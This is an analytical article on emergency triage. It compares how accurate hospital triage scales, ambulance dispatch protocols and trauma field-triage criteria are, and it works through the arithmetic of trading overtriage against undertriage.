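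If he had described a sharp pain in one spot that got worse with each deep breath, the nurse could have ruled out cardiac pain and moved on to yellow, where this kind of pain is a discriminator and the maximum wait is 60 minutes. A patient with only a mild, recent ache would have reached green. Mackway-Jones and colleagues note that patients largely reach green by default, once the nurse has excluded everything above it.

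### Why the method ranks many patients too high

If the man with the sore shoulder turns out to have indigestion, a researcher will count him as overtriaged, although the nurse followed the method exactly. Whenever the nurse is unsure, the patient gets a higher priority, so any doubt about a healthy patient leads to overtriage.

Having more discriminators also increases overtriage. A patient without an emergency avoids red and orange only if the nurse correctly rules out every discriminator at both levels, which on the chest pain chart means at least seven. If the nurse ruled out each one correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, only about 70% of these patients (0.95⁷) would avoid red and orange, and the other 30% would be overtriaged. At 99% per discriminator, 93% would avoid them. Real errors overlap, because a patient who seems breathless may also seem to be in shock,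 so overtriage is less common than this calculation suggests. Still, each discriminator that the group adds to the top of a chart can catch more emergencies and will also catch more patients who do not have one.

This cautious rule can still miss emergencies because it protects a patient only when the nurse has a doubt. If the nurse is wrongly confident that a pain comes from a muscle, or if a serious illness produces none of the listed signs, the patient moves down the chart.

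### What a maximum wait adds to a rank

A rank tells staff whom to see next. It does not tell them whether they are seeing people soon enough. A yellow patient who is third in the queue may wait 20 minutes on a quiet morning and five hours on a bad night, and the rank is the same. The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and the Australasian Triage Scale, which also have five levels, set limits as well:

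| Level | Manchester | Canadian | Australasian | Share to be seen in time (Australasian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate | 100% |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 80% |
| 3 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 75% |
| 4 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 70% |
| 5 | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 70% |

A maximum wait is a promise that outsiders can check, because anyone with the arrival times and the times of first contact can work out how many patients waited too long. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine also sets the share of patients in each category that a department should see in time, shown in the last column. These targets allow for the fact that no department meets every limit, but a department can meet the 80% target for category 2 while one patient in five waits longer than ten minutes, whether for 12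 minutes or two hours.

A maximum wait also implies a minimum number of staff. Suppose six yellow patients arrive each hour and each needs half an hour of a doctor's time. Three doctors would just keep up if patients arrived at even intervals, but arrivals are irregular, so the department needs more than three to keep waits under an hour, even before counting red and orange patients. The limit also helps staff judge from the length of the queue whether waits are too long. If the department sees yellow patients in order of arrival and more than six are waiting, the first has probably waited over an hour.

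Staff can also use the limit to choose the next patient. Suppose a green patient has waited 115 minutes and a yellow patient has waited ten. The yellow patient goes first if staff rank by colour, but the green patient goes first if they rank by time remaining, with five minutes left against 50. Ranking by time remaining works well when the department can meet all of its limits, since the yellow patient will still be seen within the hour. It works badly when the department has fallen behind, because a green patient who has waited three hours, and is an hour over the limit, would go ahead of a yellow patient who has just arrived and is in more danger. If staff rank strictly by colour, though, green patients may never reach the front of the queue on a busy night.

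Mackway-Jones and colleagues describe under-resourced departments that concentrated on their sickest patients while people with minor problems waited a long time. They say hospitals found it easier to blame triage than to admit they were short of staff. Their manual separates a patient's priority from how the department organises care. A hospital may treat minor injuries in a separate, faster stream, and the colours then set the order within each stream.

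Maximum waits also tempt full departments to label some orange patients yellow, which can improve their record of meeting those limits. The Emergency Nurses Association tried to remove this temptation from the Emergency Severity Index.

### Where the minutes come from

The Manchester limits came from a comparison of existing local scales, a sample of which Mackway-Jones and colleagues reproduce. All of the scales had a top level with no wait. For the second level, one department allowed up to 15 minutes, two allowed up to ten and another allowed five to ten. For the third, one allowed 60 minutes and another 30 to 60. After comparing the scales, the group quickly agreed on a common one, which emergency doctors and nurses developed into the United Kingdom scale at national meetings. The editors acknowledge that departments set their own targets, which are "influenced by politics as much as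 medicine", particularly for the less urgent levels.

The table also suggests that the time limits depend little on evidence about patients. The Manchester scale allows a level 3 patient to wait twice as long as the Canadian and Australasian scales do. Part of the difference could be justified if the scales put different patients in level 3, but nobody derived the limits that way. Zachariasse and colleagues conclude that expert opinion shaped most triage systems, and they know of no controlled trial that tested whether triage improves patients' outcomes.

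Good evidence for a 60-minute limit would show how the risk of harm grows with delay among yellow patients. Ordinary hospital records are a poor source for this because doctors and nurses first see the yellow patients who look worst. Short waits are therefore associated with bad outcomes, and a simple comparison could make waiting look safe.

### How accurately nurses use the Manchester system

The largest comparison between hospitals is *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, whose panel-made reference standard was described earlier. It covers 288,663 patients who came to three hospitals over a year each between 2010 and 2012. Erasmus MC is a university hospital in Rotterdam that takes many complex cases, Maasstad is a teaching hospital in the same city, and Fernando Fonseca is a large community hospital in the Lisbon area where many people come with minor complaints.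 Trained nurses used a computer version of the charts. The researchers treated red and orange as high urgency:

| | Erasmus MC | Maasstad | Fernando Fonseca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, adults | 47% | 72% | 87% |
| Specificity, adults | 94% | 87% | 84% |
| Sensitivity, children under 16 | 65% | 66% | 83% |
| Specificity, children under 16 | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| Sensitivity for intensive care or death in the department, adults | 80% | 86% | 84% |
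| Sensitivity for intensive care or death in the department, children | 66% | 91% | 77% |

In the first row, nurses at Erasmus MC seem to miss more than half of all adult emergencies, and nurses at Fernando Fonseca only one in eight. Part of the gap is because nurses at Erasmus MC rated fewer patients red or orange (11%, against 17% at Fernando Fonseca), which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Another part is because Fernando Fonseca had no data on emergency surgery or on admission to high care, a level below intensive care, so some emergencies that its nurses missed were not counted. All three hospitals recorded intensive care in a similar way, and by that standard adult sensitivity lies between 80% and 86%. Nurses still gave a yellow, green or blue rating to at least one in seven adults who needed intensive care or died in the department. The 91% for children at Maasstad is based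 on only 11 cases.

The study's hospitals rank differently again on undertriage. Fernando Fonseca has the best adult sensitivity but also the highest undertriage rate, at 14.1% of all adults, against 11.5% at Erasmus MC and 6.2% at Maasstad. This is possible because sensitivity concerns only the most urgent patients, while the undertriage rate also includes anyone whom nurses rated green or blue and who then needed a hospital bed, a nebuliser or medicine by vein. The width of the study's confidence interval implies that Fernando Fonseca had roughly 700 truly urgent adults, so nearly all of its 24,981 undertriaged adults must be patients whom nurses rated green or blue. Overtriage, counted the same way, was much more common than undertriage at every hospital, at 27–44% of adults and 37–50% of children.

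The chest pain chart did worse than the system as a whole. Its sensitivity among adults was below 50%, as was that of the charts for abdominal pain, limb problems and "Unwell adult". All four are common complaints with many harmless causes. Accuracy also fell with age and was lowest for patients over 80.

A 2014 review of 12 studies had already called the Manchester system's safety low because nurses undertriaged many patients and often missed the most urgent ones. The nurses usually agreed well with one another, so careless or inconsistent use probably doesn't fully explain the misses.

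The system appears stable over time. *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026) followed 355,135 patients at one German university hospital from 2014 to 2023, through staff turnover and the pandemic. It measured how well the colours predicted admission using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who was admitted had a more urgent colour than one who was not. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 for intensive care and between 0.72 and 0.76 for any hospital admission. The differences between the Rotterdam and Lisbon hospitals are therefore unlikely to be random drift from year to year, and probably reflect lasting differences in patients, records and local habits.

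### Whether one five-level scale is better than another

Nobody has shown that any of the established five-level scales is better than the others. Zachariasse and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage systems, but 25 of the systems had only one evaluation. Only the Canadian, Manchester and Emergency Severity Index scales had enough evaluations to compare, and the results were too varied to pool. Sensitivity for intensive care admission ranged from 58% to 88% in adults and from 71% to 93% in children, and no scale stood out. Two thirds of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and three quarters covered a single hospital.

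Studies that compare scales on the same patients should be more informative, but in most of them the same nurse applied both scales, or a second nurse knew the first result. Either would make the scales look more alike than they are. In *Comparison of an informally structured triage system, the emergency severity index* (2011), six nurses rated 900 patients with three systems, and an expert panel judged 421 of them. According to Zachariasse and colleagues, nurses undertriaged 8.3% with the Manchester system and 13.5% with the Emergency Severity Index, but the Manchester system produced more overtriage. One would expect both results from a rule that moves patients up when the nurse is in doubt. There is somewhat better evidence for five-level scales over hospitals' own informal scales with three or four levels, since the five-level scale did better in seven of ten comparisons.

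The largest direct comparison seems to favour the Emergency Severity Index. In *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues (2025) analysed 696,518 visits to seven Dutch emergency departments between 2017 and 2022. The departments used the Manchester system, the Emergency Severity Index or the Netherlands Triage Standard, a six-level scale that Dutch general practice centres and ambulance control rooms also use. The researchers concluded that the Emergency Severity Index best separates low from high urgency and carries less risk of undertriage.

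Their headline figures overstate the difference. The mortality figures for the lowest group, which the previous section found implausible as death rates, are in fact the share of each scale's hospital deaths that came from that group. The headline admission figures for the lowest group (3.9%, 23.1% and 34.3%) match the sum of three percentages with different denominators, so they are not rates either. The counts in the paper allow a fairer comparison:

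| | Manchester | Emergency Severity Index | Netherlands Triage Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the two highest levels | 20.8% | 18.3% | 25.7% |
| Intensive care admissions that came from those levels | 84.3% | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| Patients in the lowest group | 29.2% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| Lowest group: admitted to a ward or higher care | 18.9% | 6.8% | 26.3% |
| Lowest group: later died in hospital | 0.37% | 0.12% | 0.65% |

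The Manchester system and the Emergency Severity Index identify the sickest patients almost equally well. The Dutch standard looks weaker, since nurses who used it gave high priority to more patients but still missed more of those who went to intensive care. The Emergency Severity Index has a clear advantage in its lowest group, where patients were a third as likely to die as those in the Manchester system's lowest group. This is partly because the index keeps that group small by placing anyone who seems to need two types of resource in level 3 or above. Nurses using the index put 69% of patients in level 3, compared with 50% in the Manchester system's middle level, and 37% of all deaths in hospital were among the index's level 3 patients.

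Only one of the six hospitals used the Emergency Severity Index, so the scale's results cannot be separated from the effects of that hospital's patients, staff and habits. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, complaint and whether the hospital was academic, but the three-hospital study found that one scale can perform very differently in two hospitals in the same city. Two of the Dutch hospitals switched from the Netherlands Triage Standard to the Manchester system in 2018. Comparing each one before and after the switch would have removed much of this problem, but the main results pool all hospitals that used a given scale.

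## Medical priority dispatch: scripted questions and determinant codes

An ambulance call-taker has less information than a triage nurse, because nobody has taken the patient's pulse and the caller is often a frightened relative. Dispatch systems help by grouping calls by chief complaint, such as chest pain or falls. The Medical Priority Dispatch System, found mainly in English-speaking countries, gives the call-taker a script of questions. Criteria-based dispatch, more common in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe, lists the criteria for each priority and lets call-takers rely on their experience to choose the questions.

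### One call, from the address to the code

Suppose a woman calls because her husband has fallen to the floor and is shaking. The call-taker asks for the address and her phone number, so that an ambulance can find the house even if the call drops, then asks what exactly happened, how old he is, whether he is awake and whether he is breathing. *Emergency Medical Dispatching*, an American public information page, lists the questions in this order. If he were not breathing, the call-taker could assign the most urgent level at once and start explaining chest compressions.

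The question about what happened is deliberately open-ended. Patterson, writing in the journal of the academy that maintains the protocols, says callers tend to diagnose the problem themselves, or have several problems and mention the wrong one first. The call-taker has to work out the chief complaint from the caller's account.

The husband is breathing but unconscious, so the call-taker opens protocol 12, for seizures. Each protocol has fixed key questions, which in most protocols include whether the patient is completely alert and whether he is breathing normally. Fraizer explains in *Completely Alert?* that the entry questions establish only whether a patient is conscious and breathing, while the key questions establish how alert the patient is and how well he is breathing. The wife says that her husband has had three seizures and has not woken up between them. Her answers lead to the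 determinant code 12-D-2, which goes to the dispatcher while the call-taker stays on the line and tells her to move hard furniture out of his way.

*Determinant Codes Versus Response* (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2001), an extract from the system's textbook, explains the code 12-D-2. The 12 is the protocol, the D is the level (Delta), and the 2 identifies a description within that level, here "continuous or multiple seizures". Code 12-C-3 means a seizure in someone with a history of heart disease. Some codes end in a letter that helps responders prepare. For instance, 27-D-3s is a stabbing and 27-D-3g is a shooting, and police need to keep a greater distance from a gun than from a knife.

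The textbook's 2001 count was 296 codes. Art Braunschweiger, who works for the company that sells the system, gives 1,828 for version 13.0, though the two counts may treat the codes' final letters differently.

### Levels that are not a simple order

The six levels run from Omega through Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta to Echo, which looks like a scale of severity. Clawson and Dernocoeur say that it is not one. The four middle levels combine two separate decisions: whether the crew should drive with lights and sirens, and whether the patient needs advanced life support (paramedics with a wide range of drugs and procedures) or only basic life support. In the usual arrangement, they fit into a square:

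| | Basic crew is enough | Patient needs an advanced crew |
|---|---|---|
| Lights and sirens | Bravo | Delta |
| Normal driving | Alpha | Charlie |

A Bravo patient can therefore get an ambulance sooner than a Charlie patient, even though Charlie comes later in the alphabet. The two remaining levels lie outside the square. Echo is for patients who need the nearest trained person of any kind, including a police officer or firefighter, and Omega is for callers who may not need an ambulance.

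The square is only a starting point, because the academy fixes each code and its level but lets each service choose any response to it. In theory a service could have had 296 different responses in 2001, but Clawson and Dernocoeur estimate that the average service used about three.

Services choose different responses to the same code. For a patient with abdominal pain who is not alert (1-D-1), ICEMA, a Californian emergency medical agency, sends an advanced crew first. The Australian state of Victoria moved the same code from Code 1, its most urgent response, to Code 2. The Parliament of Victoria's *Dispatch Grid Changes and Explanatory Notes* gives the example of a patient with chronic liver disease who turned out to be drunk. Greenville County in South Carolina names its responses with the same words the dispatch system uses for its code levels, so a patient who is not breathing effectively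 (6-E-1, an Echo code) gets the county's "Charlie" response. The textbook warns against this practice and suggests names such as X-Ray, Yankee and Zulu.

Call-takers have much less freedom. They may send more than the code prescribes, but they may send less only if the patient has improved. Their judgement can therefore prevent undertriage or increase overtriage, but it can hardly ever reduce overtriage.

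### How often the priority is right

Bohm and Kurland rated the evidence on dispatch accuracy as low to very low, using GRADE, a standard method for judging how far a body of research can be trusted. Nearly all of their 18 studies looked back at existing records, and researchers defined specificity, overtriage and undertriage in different ways. The most useful studies for comparing services are those that checked the priority of ordinary calls against a later assessment of the patient:

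| Service | How call-takers decide | Truly urgent calls | Sensitivity | Specificity | High-priority calls that were urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perth, Australia | Medical Priority script | 3.3% | 93.3% | 48.7% | 5.8% |
| Quebec City region, Canada | Same script, provincial priorities | 20.3% | 94.5% | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| Switzerland, 2015 | Criteria | 14% | 86% | 48% | 21.7% |
| Switzerland, 2017 | Criteria | 13% | 86.8% | 67.4% | 29.2% |
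| Rovigo, Italy | Nurses' own experience | 11% | 78.0% | 83.8% | 36.6% |

The base rates for Switzerland and Italy can be calculated from the other columns. The rows cannot be ranked because they do not share a reference standard. In Rovigo, for instance, "urgent" meant needing a doctor's intervention on the way to hospital. The rows do suggest a trade-off, since the two scripted services caught more emergencies but also rushed more ambulances to people who did not need them.

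*Association between ambulance dispatch priority and patient condition* (2016) covers every emergency ambulance dispatch in Perth over 18 months, 211,473 in all. The researchers counted a case as time-critical if the crew drove the patient to hospital at the highest priority, or if the patient died after the crew tried resuscitation. Call-takers gave the highest priority to 111,485 cases, of which 6,520 were time-critical, about one in 17. Of the 99,988 cases with a lower priority, 467 were time-critical, about one in 214.

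Bohm and Kurland's review gives Perth's negative predictive value as 0.47%. This must be a mistake, because it would mean that nearly all lower-priority cases were time-critical. In the original paper, 0.47% is the false omission rate, the share of lower-priority cases that were time-critical, so the negative predictive value is 99.5%.

In Perth, calls about seizures and breathing problems had more missed cases than the average rate would predict, while calls about chest pain, heart problems, headache and collapse from an unknown cause had more false alarms.

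In the Swiss studies, undertriage was 4.6% and 3% of the calls ranked low, and overtriage was 78% and 71% of the calls ranked high. Sensitivity was 86–87%, so call-takers ranked about one in seven severely ill patients too low.

A service can overtriage heavily and still miss many emergencies. Bohm and Kurland illustrate this with a Dutch study of helicopter dispatch to injured patients, in which overtriage was 44% and undertriage was about 20%.

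### Same codes, different priorities

The Canadian figures come from *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025). Quebec's call-takers use the standard questions and codes, but a provincial committee assigns the priorities. The study compared the priorities of 96,099 dispatches in the Quebec City region, from the same five months of 2021, 2022 and 2023, with the crews' choices of urgent or ordinary transport to hospital. By the paper's counts, 79% of dispatches were urgent (the abstract gives 61.8%), but crews found only 20.3% of patients unstable or potentially unstable. The study excluded almost 31,000 calls in which the patient refused transport or someone cancelled the ambulance. Many of these were probably minor, so true overtriage may be higher.

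Nicoletta and colleagues calculated that under the standard levels, with Charlie, Delta and Echo counted as urgent, sensitivity would have been 90.0% instead of 94.5%, and specificity 32.6% instead of 25.0%. The province's priorities caught about 870 more urgent patients but led to about 5,800 more urgent dispatches to stable ones, or roughly seven for each extra patient caught. The AUC was 0.70 either way, so the committee had made the system more cautious but no better at distinguishing urgent patients from stable ones. Contrary to the textbook, the comparison treats the levels as a simple order, with Bravo below Charlie. But every ambulance in the region has a basic crew, so the distinction between crews has no practical use there.

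In June 2023 the committee raised the priority of 102 codes and lowered that of 24. Sensitivity then rose from 94.4% to 95.5% and specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%. But sensitivity had risen by as much the year before, so the revision may not explain the whole change.

Every call about chest pain, breathing difficulty, stroke, unconsciousness, seizures or a traffic accident got an urgent priority, however the caller answered the key questions. Together with calls about a few rarer complaints treated the same way, these made up 40% of dispatches and included 62% of all urgent patients. Sensitivity for these complaints was therefore 100% regardless of how well the questions work, though the answers could still affect which urgent priority a call got. In the remaining calls, where the answers could lower the priority, sensitivity was about 85% and specificity about 38%.

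A favourable American result needs the same caution. IAED Journal's *Blast From the Past* describes a study of more than 65,000 cases in which the three highest levels had a sensitivity of 100% for breathing problems and 98–99% for chest pain and stroke, judged by whether crews then gave advanced treatment. Sensitivity could be this high simply because nearly all such calls get one of those levels.

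Most of the misses involve vague complaints. Of the 1,082 urgent patients whom Quebec's call-takers ranked low, 429 were on the "sick person" protocol, which takes people with no clearer complaint, and 254 had fallen. Nicoletta and colleagues instead highlight allergic reactions, which had an undertriage rate of 18%, but that was only 19 of 107 low-priority calls. A Finnish study of 6,416 dispatches, *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, found that dispatchers and crews agreed on the priority in 92% of calls about cardiac arrest but 12% of calls about unspecific symptoms. Serious illnesses can have vague symptoms. In one study in Bohm and Kurland's review, more than a tenth of stroke patients had the chief complaint "sick person" and about another tenth had fallen.

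### Recognising a stopped heart by telephone

Cardiac arrest is the most important condition for a call-taker to recognize, because a bystander can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. The call-taker must establish that the patient is unconscious and that breathing is absent or abnormal. Abnormal breathing is hard to identify by phone, because someone whose heart has just stopped may gasp for a while and the caller may describe this as breathing.

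Call-takers recognised between 66% and 93% of cardiac arrests in the studies that Bohm and Kurland reviewed. The lowest figure comes from Canada. The highest comes from a Japanese service that had rewritten its protocol around different patterns of abnormal breathing, though another Japanese service reached only 73% with a revised protocol. Call-takers recognised 81% of arrests in Denmark and 86% in Sweden, and in both countries the researchers found more recognised arrests when they listened to the recordings, so some of the variation between studies may come from how they measured recognition.

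Specificity ranged from 32% to 99.6%, largely because some researchers included mainly calls about suspected or confirmed cardiac arrests and others included all emergency calls. In a British study of 469,400 calls to a service using NHS Pathways, call-takers recognised 75.9% of arrests with a specificity of 98.6%, but only 26.8% of the arrests they suspected were real. These figures imply about 2,400 recognised arrests, 750 missed ones and 6,500 false alarms.

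If software listened to all of those calls and its specificity were one percentage point lower than the call-takers', it would raise about 4,700 more false alarms. Nicoletta and colleagues suggest machine learning as an aid to dispatch and cite a 2021 study by Byrsell and colleagues on recognising cardiac arrests during emergency calls. That study tested software on past calls, which can show how often and how early it would have raised an alarm, but not whether a busy call-taker would have acted on it.

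### Two Swedish comparisons

Most Swedish regions use a criteria-based protocol, the Medical Index. Its 30 chapters, one for each main complaint, list conditions under three priorities. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, by Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, used a simulation to test it against RETTS-A, a new protocol adapted from a hospital triage scale. Fifty-three call-takers each took 26 calls, half with each protocol, from actors working from scripts based on real recordings. Eight experts had agreed beforehand on the right priority for each script.

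In the 1,293 calls, call-takers using the Medical Index undertriaged 6.3% of all the calls that got a priority and overtriaged 37.9%. With RETTS-A, they undertriaged 23.4% and overtriaged 28.6%. The comparison favored the Medical Index, so the higher undertriage with RETTS-A doesn't by itself show that the new protocol is dangerous. The call-takers already used the Medical Index at work, but had only written material and a half-hour meeting to learn RETTS-A, which contains medical terms that many of them did not know. RETTS-A also has four levels instead of three, which gives call-takers more chances to choose the wrong one.

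Torlén and colleagues therefore merged the top two RETTS-A levels, which raised the protocol's share of correct priorities from 48% to 66%, compared with 55% for the Medical Index. But by the study's figures, about 69% of the RETTS-A calls belonged in the merged level, so a call-taker who put every caller there without asking anything would have been right more often than the participants. The test can't show which protocol is better, but it does show that the number of levels can change which one scores higher.

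Swedish call-takers need no medical background and train for 14 weeks, but they can ask a nurse to advise them or take over a call. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) checked 22,345 calls that call-takers handled alone and 1,158 handled with nurse support against the ambulance crews' assessments. Undertriage was 22.9% without a nurse and 32.0% with one, while overtriage was 26.4% in both groups.

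How calls were selected could explain this. Call-takers had no rules on when to ask for a nurse, and they had told other researchers that complicated, diffuse calls were the hardest, so they probably passed on more of those. The researchers did not know what symptoms the callers had reported. They note that the five most common conditions were the same in both groups, but this is weak reassurance because two calls about chest pain can differ greatly in difficulty. The data also cover only calls that led to an ambulance, so they leave out any callers whom nurses correctly persuaded that they did not need one.

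A difference in the number of emergencies cannot explain the higher undertriage among nurse-supported calls. Crews found 33% of the nurse-supported patients urgent, against 45% of the others, and a group with fewer urgent patients should have less undertriage as a share of all calls. Nurses also seem to have used a higher threshold, giving top priority to 20% of calls, whereas call-takers alone gave it to 43%. Sensitivity for the most urgent patients was accordingly lower with a nurse (29.6% against 54.6%) and specificity higher (84.8% against 67.3%). This pattern would be expected if nurses were more confident about telling callers to wait, but it could also arise if call-takers asked for help mostly with calls they already suspected were not urgent. Assigning calls to nurses at random would separate the two explanations.

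### What a script buys and what it loses

The academy favors a script because it holds that precise wording gets precise answers. IAED Journal's *Precise Language Matters* argues that call-takers should ask the key questions exactly as written, because even experienced professionals miss things under time pressure. A script also lets a service employ people without clinical training, but the Swedish example shows that criteria allow this too. Unlike criteria, a script requires two call-takers to ask the same caller the same questions, so a reviewer can check from a recording whether they did.

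Standard codes also let a service change its decisions without retraining call-takers. Quebec's committee could alter 126 rows of a table and measure the effect on 6,263 calls. If priorities had depended on each call-taker's interview, the committee would have had to change every call-taker's habits and could hardly have told which change had worked.

Scripting mainly loses information that the questions don't cover. An experienced call-taker can send a higher response if a caller sounds much sicker than the answers suggest, but still has to send the ambulance if the caller sounds much less sick. The script also depends on the choice of protocol, the one step it cannot fully prescribe. If a stroke patient's daughter reports a fall and the call-taker opens the protocol for falls, most of the questions that follow will be about injuries.

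*Does the MPDS Over-Triage?*, published in the academy's *IAED Journal*, attributes much of the overtriage to ambulance services underusing the six levels. It also says the growing practice of sending Bravo crews without sirens appears very safe. The Canadian data only partly support blaming the services. Quebec's own priorities added to overtriage, but under the standard levels about three quarters of urgent dispatches would still have gone to stable patients.

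This does not show whether a script is better than experience, and none of the 18 studies in Bohm and Kurland's review compared a scripted system with a criteria-based one on the same calls.

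## Trauma field triage: accepting overtriage to keep undertriage low

An ambulance crew that reaches an injured patient has to choose a hospital. The nearest one can treat most injuries. A trauma centre has surgeons and specialists ready for the worst ones, but it may be further away and has limited places. Emergency services call this choice field triage. Trauma surgeons have been unusually open about preferring to send some patients to a trauma centre unnecessarily rather than miss patients who need one.

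Trauma systems prefer overtriage to undertriage because trauma centres seem to save lives. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites a large American study in which seriously injured adults treated at a Level I centre, the highest grade, were 20% less likely to die in hospital and 25% less likely to die within a year than those treated at a hospital that was not a trauma centre. A Level I centre admits at least 1,200 injured patients a year, or 240 with severe injuries, and has a trauma surgeon in the building day and night. If the crew takes a severely injured patient to another hospital, the patient misses that benefit or gets it only after a transfer.

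### The red and yellow criteria

The current American guideline dates from 2021 and sorts its criteria into two groups, red for a high risk of serious injury and yellow for a moderate risk:

| Group | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Red: injury patterns | Penetrating wound to the head, neck, torso or upper part of a limb; suspected fracture of the skull, the pelvis or two long bones; unstable chest wall; new loss of movement or feeling; crushed or pulseless limb; amputation above the wrist or ankle; bleeding that needs a tourniquet or packing |
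| Red: mental status and vital signs | Unable to follow commands; fewer than 10 or more than 29 breaths a minute; respiratory distress; oxygen saturation below 90%; systolic blood pressure below 90 (below 110 from age 65, with a formula for young children); from age 10, heart rate higher than systolic pressure |
| Yellow: how the injury happened | Ejection from a car, or a death in the same car; crew had to cut the patient free; fall from more than 10 feet; pedestrian or cyclist thrown or run over |
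| Yellow: the crew's judgement | Low fall with a heavy blow to the head in a young child or older adult; anticoagulant drugs; suspected child abuse; pregnancy beyond 20 weeks; burns with other injuries |

Crews should take a patient who meets even one red criterion to the highest-level trauma centre in the region, and a patient who meets only yellow criteria preferably to a trauma centre of any level. Suppose a car has thrown a 35-year-old cyclist onto the road. She is talking, and her systolic pressure is 104, too high to meet the red criterion for low blood pressure. If her heart rate is 96, she meets only a yellow criterion. If it is 118, she meets a red criterion, because a heart rate above systolic pressure suggests blood loss.

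The 2011 version had four steps, starting with vital signs, but crews did not work in that order. In a presentation on the guideline, the American College of Surgeons (2022) quotes the remark "I see the wreck before I see the patient". The panel therefore merged the steps into two groups and arranged the criteria within each group in the order crews learn about them.

The panel also changed the test for adding a criterion. In 2011, a new criterion needed a positive predictive value of at least 20%, a measure that depends on the base rate. A new criterion now needs an AUC of at least 0.60 or a likelihood ratio of at least 2, meaning that the sign is at least twice as common among severely injured patients as among others. A systolic pressure below 90 occurs in 19% of severely injured patients and 5% of the rest, a ratio of nearly 4. But this sign misses four out of five severely injured patients,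 and the other vital signs also have low sensitivity. Injury patterns and vital signs together identify less than half of serious injuries, according to Newgard and colleagues. The yellow criteria are meant to catch more of the others, but they also bring in many patients who are not badly hurt.

### What the 5% and the 35% are shares of

The usual targets for field triage are at most 5% undertriage and 25–35% overtriage. Both appear in the American College of Surgeons' standards for trauma centres, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014). As in 2006, the 5% refers to the share of major trauma patients (here, an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more) whom crews take to a hospital that is not a trauma centre. The College also describes a stricter method, which counts only patients who went to such a hospital and died of potentially preventable causes, with a target of 1% or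 less.

The 25–35% is a share of all patients whom crews take to the trauma centre. The College's examples of patients who needed the centre are those who died, stayed in hospital for more than 48 hours, went to intensive care or had an operation. This group is broader than patients with a score of 16 or more, so the two targets use different definitions of major trauma.

The American College of Surgeons' current standards are *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025). Standard 7.2 requires centres to audit the overtriage and undertriage rates of their trauma team call-outs but sets no acceptable rate for either. Newgard and colleagues still cite targets of 5% for undertriage and 35% for overtriage, but they define overtriage as a share of the patients with minor or moderate injuries, which is a different quantity.

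The two definitions of overtriage set very different limits on how many patients without severe injuries crews can take to a trauma centre. Suppose that 31 of 1,000 injured patients are severely injured, the base rate that Fuller and colleagues found in England, and that crews take 29 of the 31 to a trauma centre. If up to 35% of the patients at the centre may be overtriaged, crews can bring only 15 others, which would need a specificity of more than 98%. If up to 35% of patients without severe injuries may be overtriaged, crews can bring 339 others and still meet the target, although 92% of the patients they bring would not be severely injured.

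### Where the threshold should be

A crew cannot know whether an injury is severe, so it has to act on an estimated probability, p. Let a needless trip to the trauma centre cost 1 unit, and let a missed severe injury cost R units, counting only the extra harm from going to the wrong hospital. The trauma centre then has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the trip is wasted only if the injury is not severe. The nearest hospital has an expected cost of p × R. The trauma centre is the better choice when

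p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + R).

If a missed severe injury is 19 times as bad as a needless trip, the threshold is 5%, since at that probability either choice has an expected harm equal to 0.95 needless trips. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. The formula can also be used in reverse to infer from a service's choices how it weighs the two errors. Quebec's dispatch committee accepted about seven extra urgent dispatches to stable patients for each extra urgent patient caught, so it treated a missed emergency as at least seven times as bad as a needless dispatch.

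The same arithmetic can be used to judge a single criterion. If 3.1% of injured patients are severely injured, a systolic pressure below 90 raises the probability of severe injury to about 11%, and a sign with the panel's minimum likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to about 6%. Either finding would justify taking the patient to a trauma centre at R = 19, but neither would at R = 4. The 2011 rule required a predictive value of 20%, which corresponds to R = 4.

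No clinical study alone can settle R, because R depends on how deaths and disability are weighed against money, travel and crowding. R also varies by place. Newgard and colleagues report that 84–88% of Americans can reach a Level I or II centre within an hour, but that substantially fewer can do so by road. A needless trip is a greater burden where the centre is far away, so R is lower there and the threshold should be higher. R is also lower for patients who gain less from a trauma centre. These may include older adults, though studies disagree on how much they benefit. For a patient with a blocked airway or in severe shock, the journey itself is dangerous, and the guideline allows crews to stop at the closest hospital first.

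### When the trauma centre fills up

So far, the formula treats places at the trauma centre as free. When beds, operating theatres or surgeons are scarce, each patient uses a place that someone else may need. Call the price of a place λ, in the same units as a needless trip. The patient takes up the place whether or not the injury is severe, so the expected cost of the trauma centre becomes (1 − p) + λ, and the threshold becomes

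p > (1 + λ) / (1 + R).

With R = 19 and plenty of empty beds, λ is zero and the threshold stays at 5%. The threshold rises to 10% if λ rises to 1, and to 20% if λ rises to 3.

To see where λ comes from, suppose that one place is left and that the next patient who would use it has a probability q of severe injury. Sending that patient elsewhere adds an expected harm of qR from a possible missed injury and avoids an expected harm of 1 − q from a possible needless trip, so λ = qR − (1 − q). When we put this into the formula, R cancels out and the threshold is q. The last place should therefore go to whichever patient is more likely to be severely injured, however bad a miss is compared with a needless trip. This assumes that every severely injured patient gains equally from the trauma centre. In practice, the crew would have to guess q, because the next patient may not have been injured yet.

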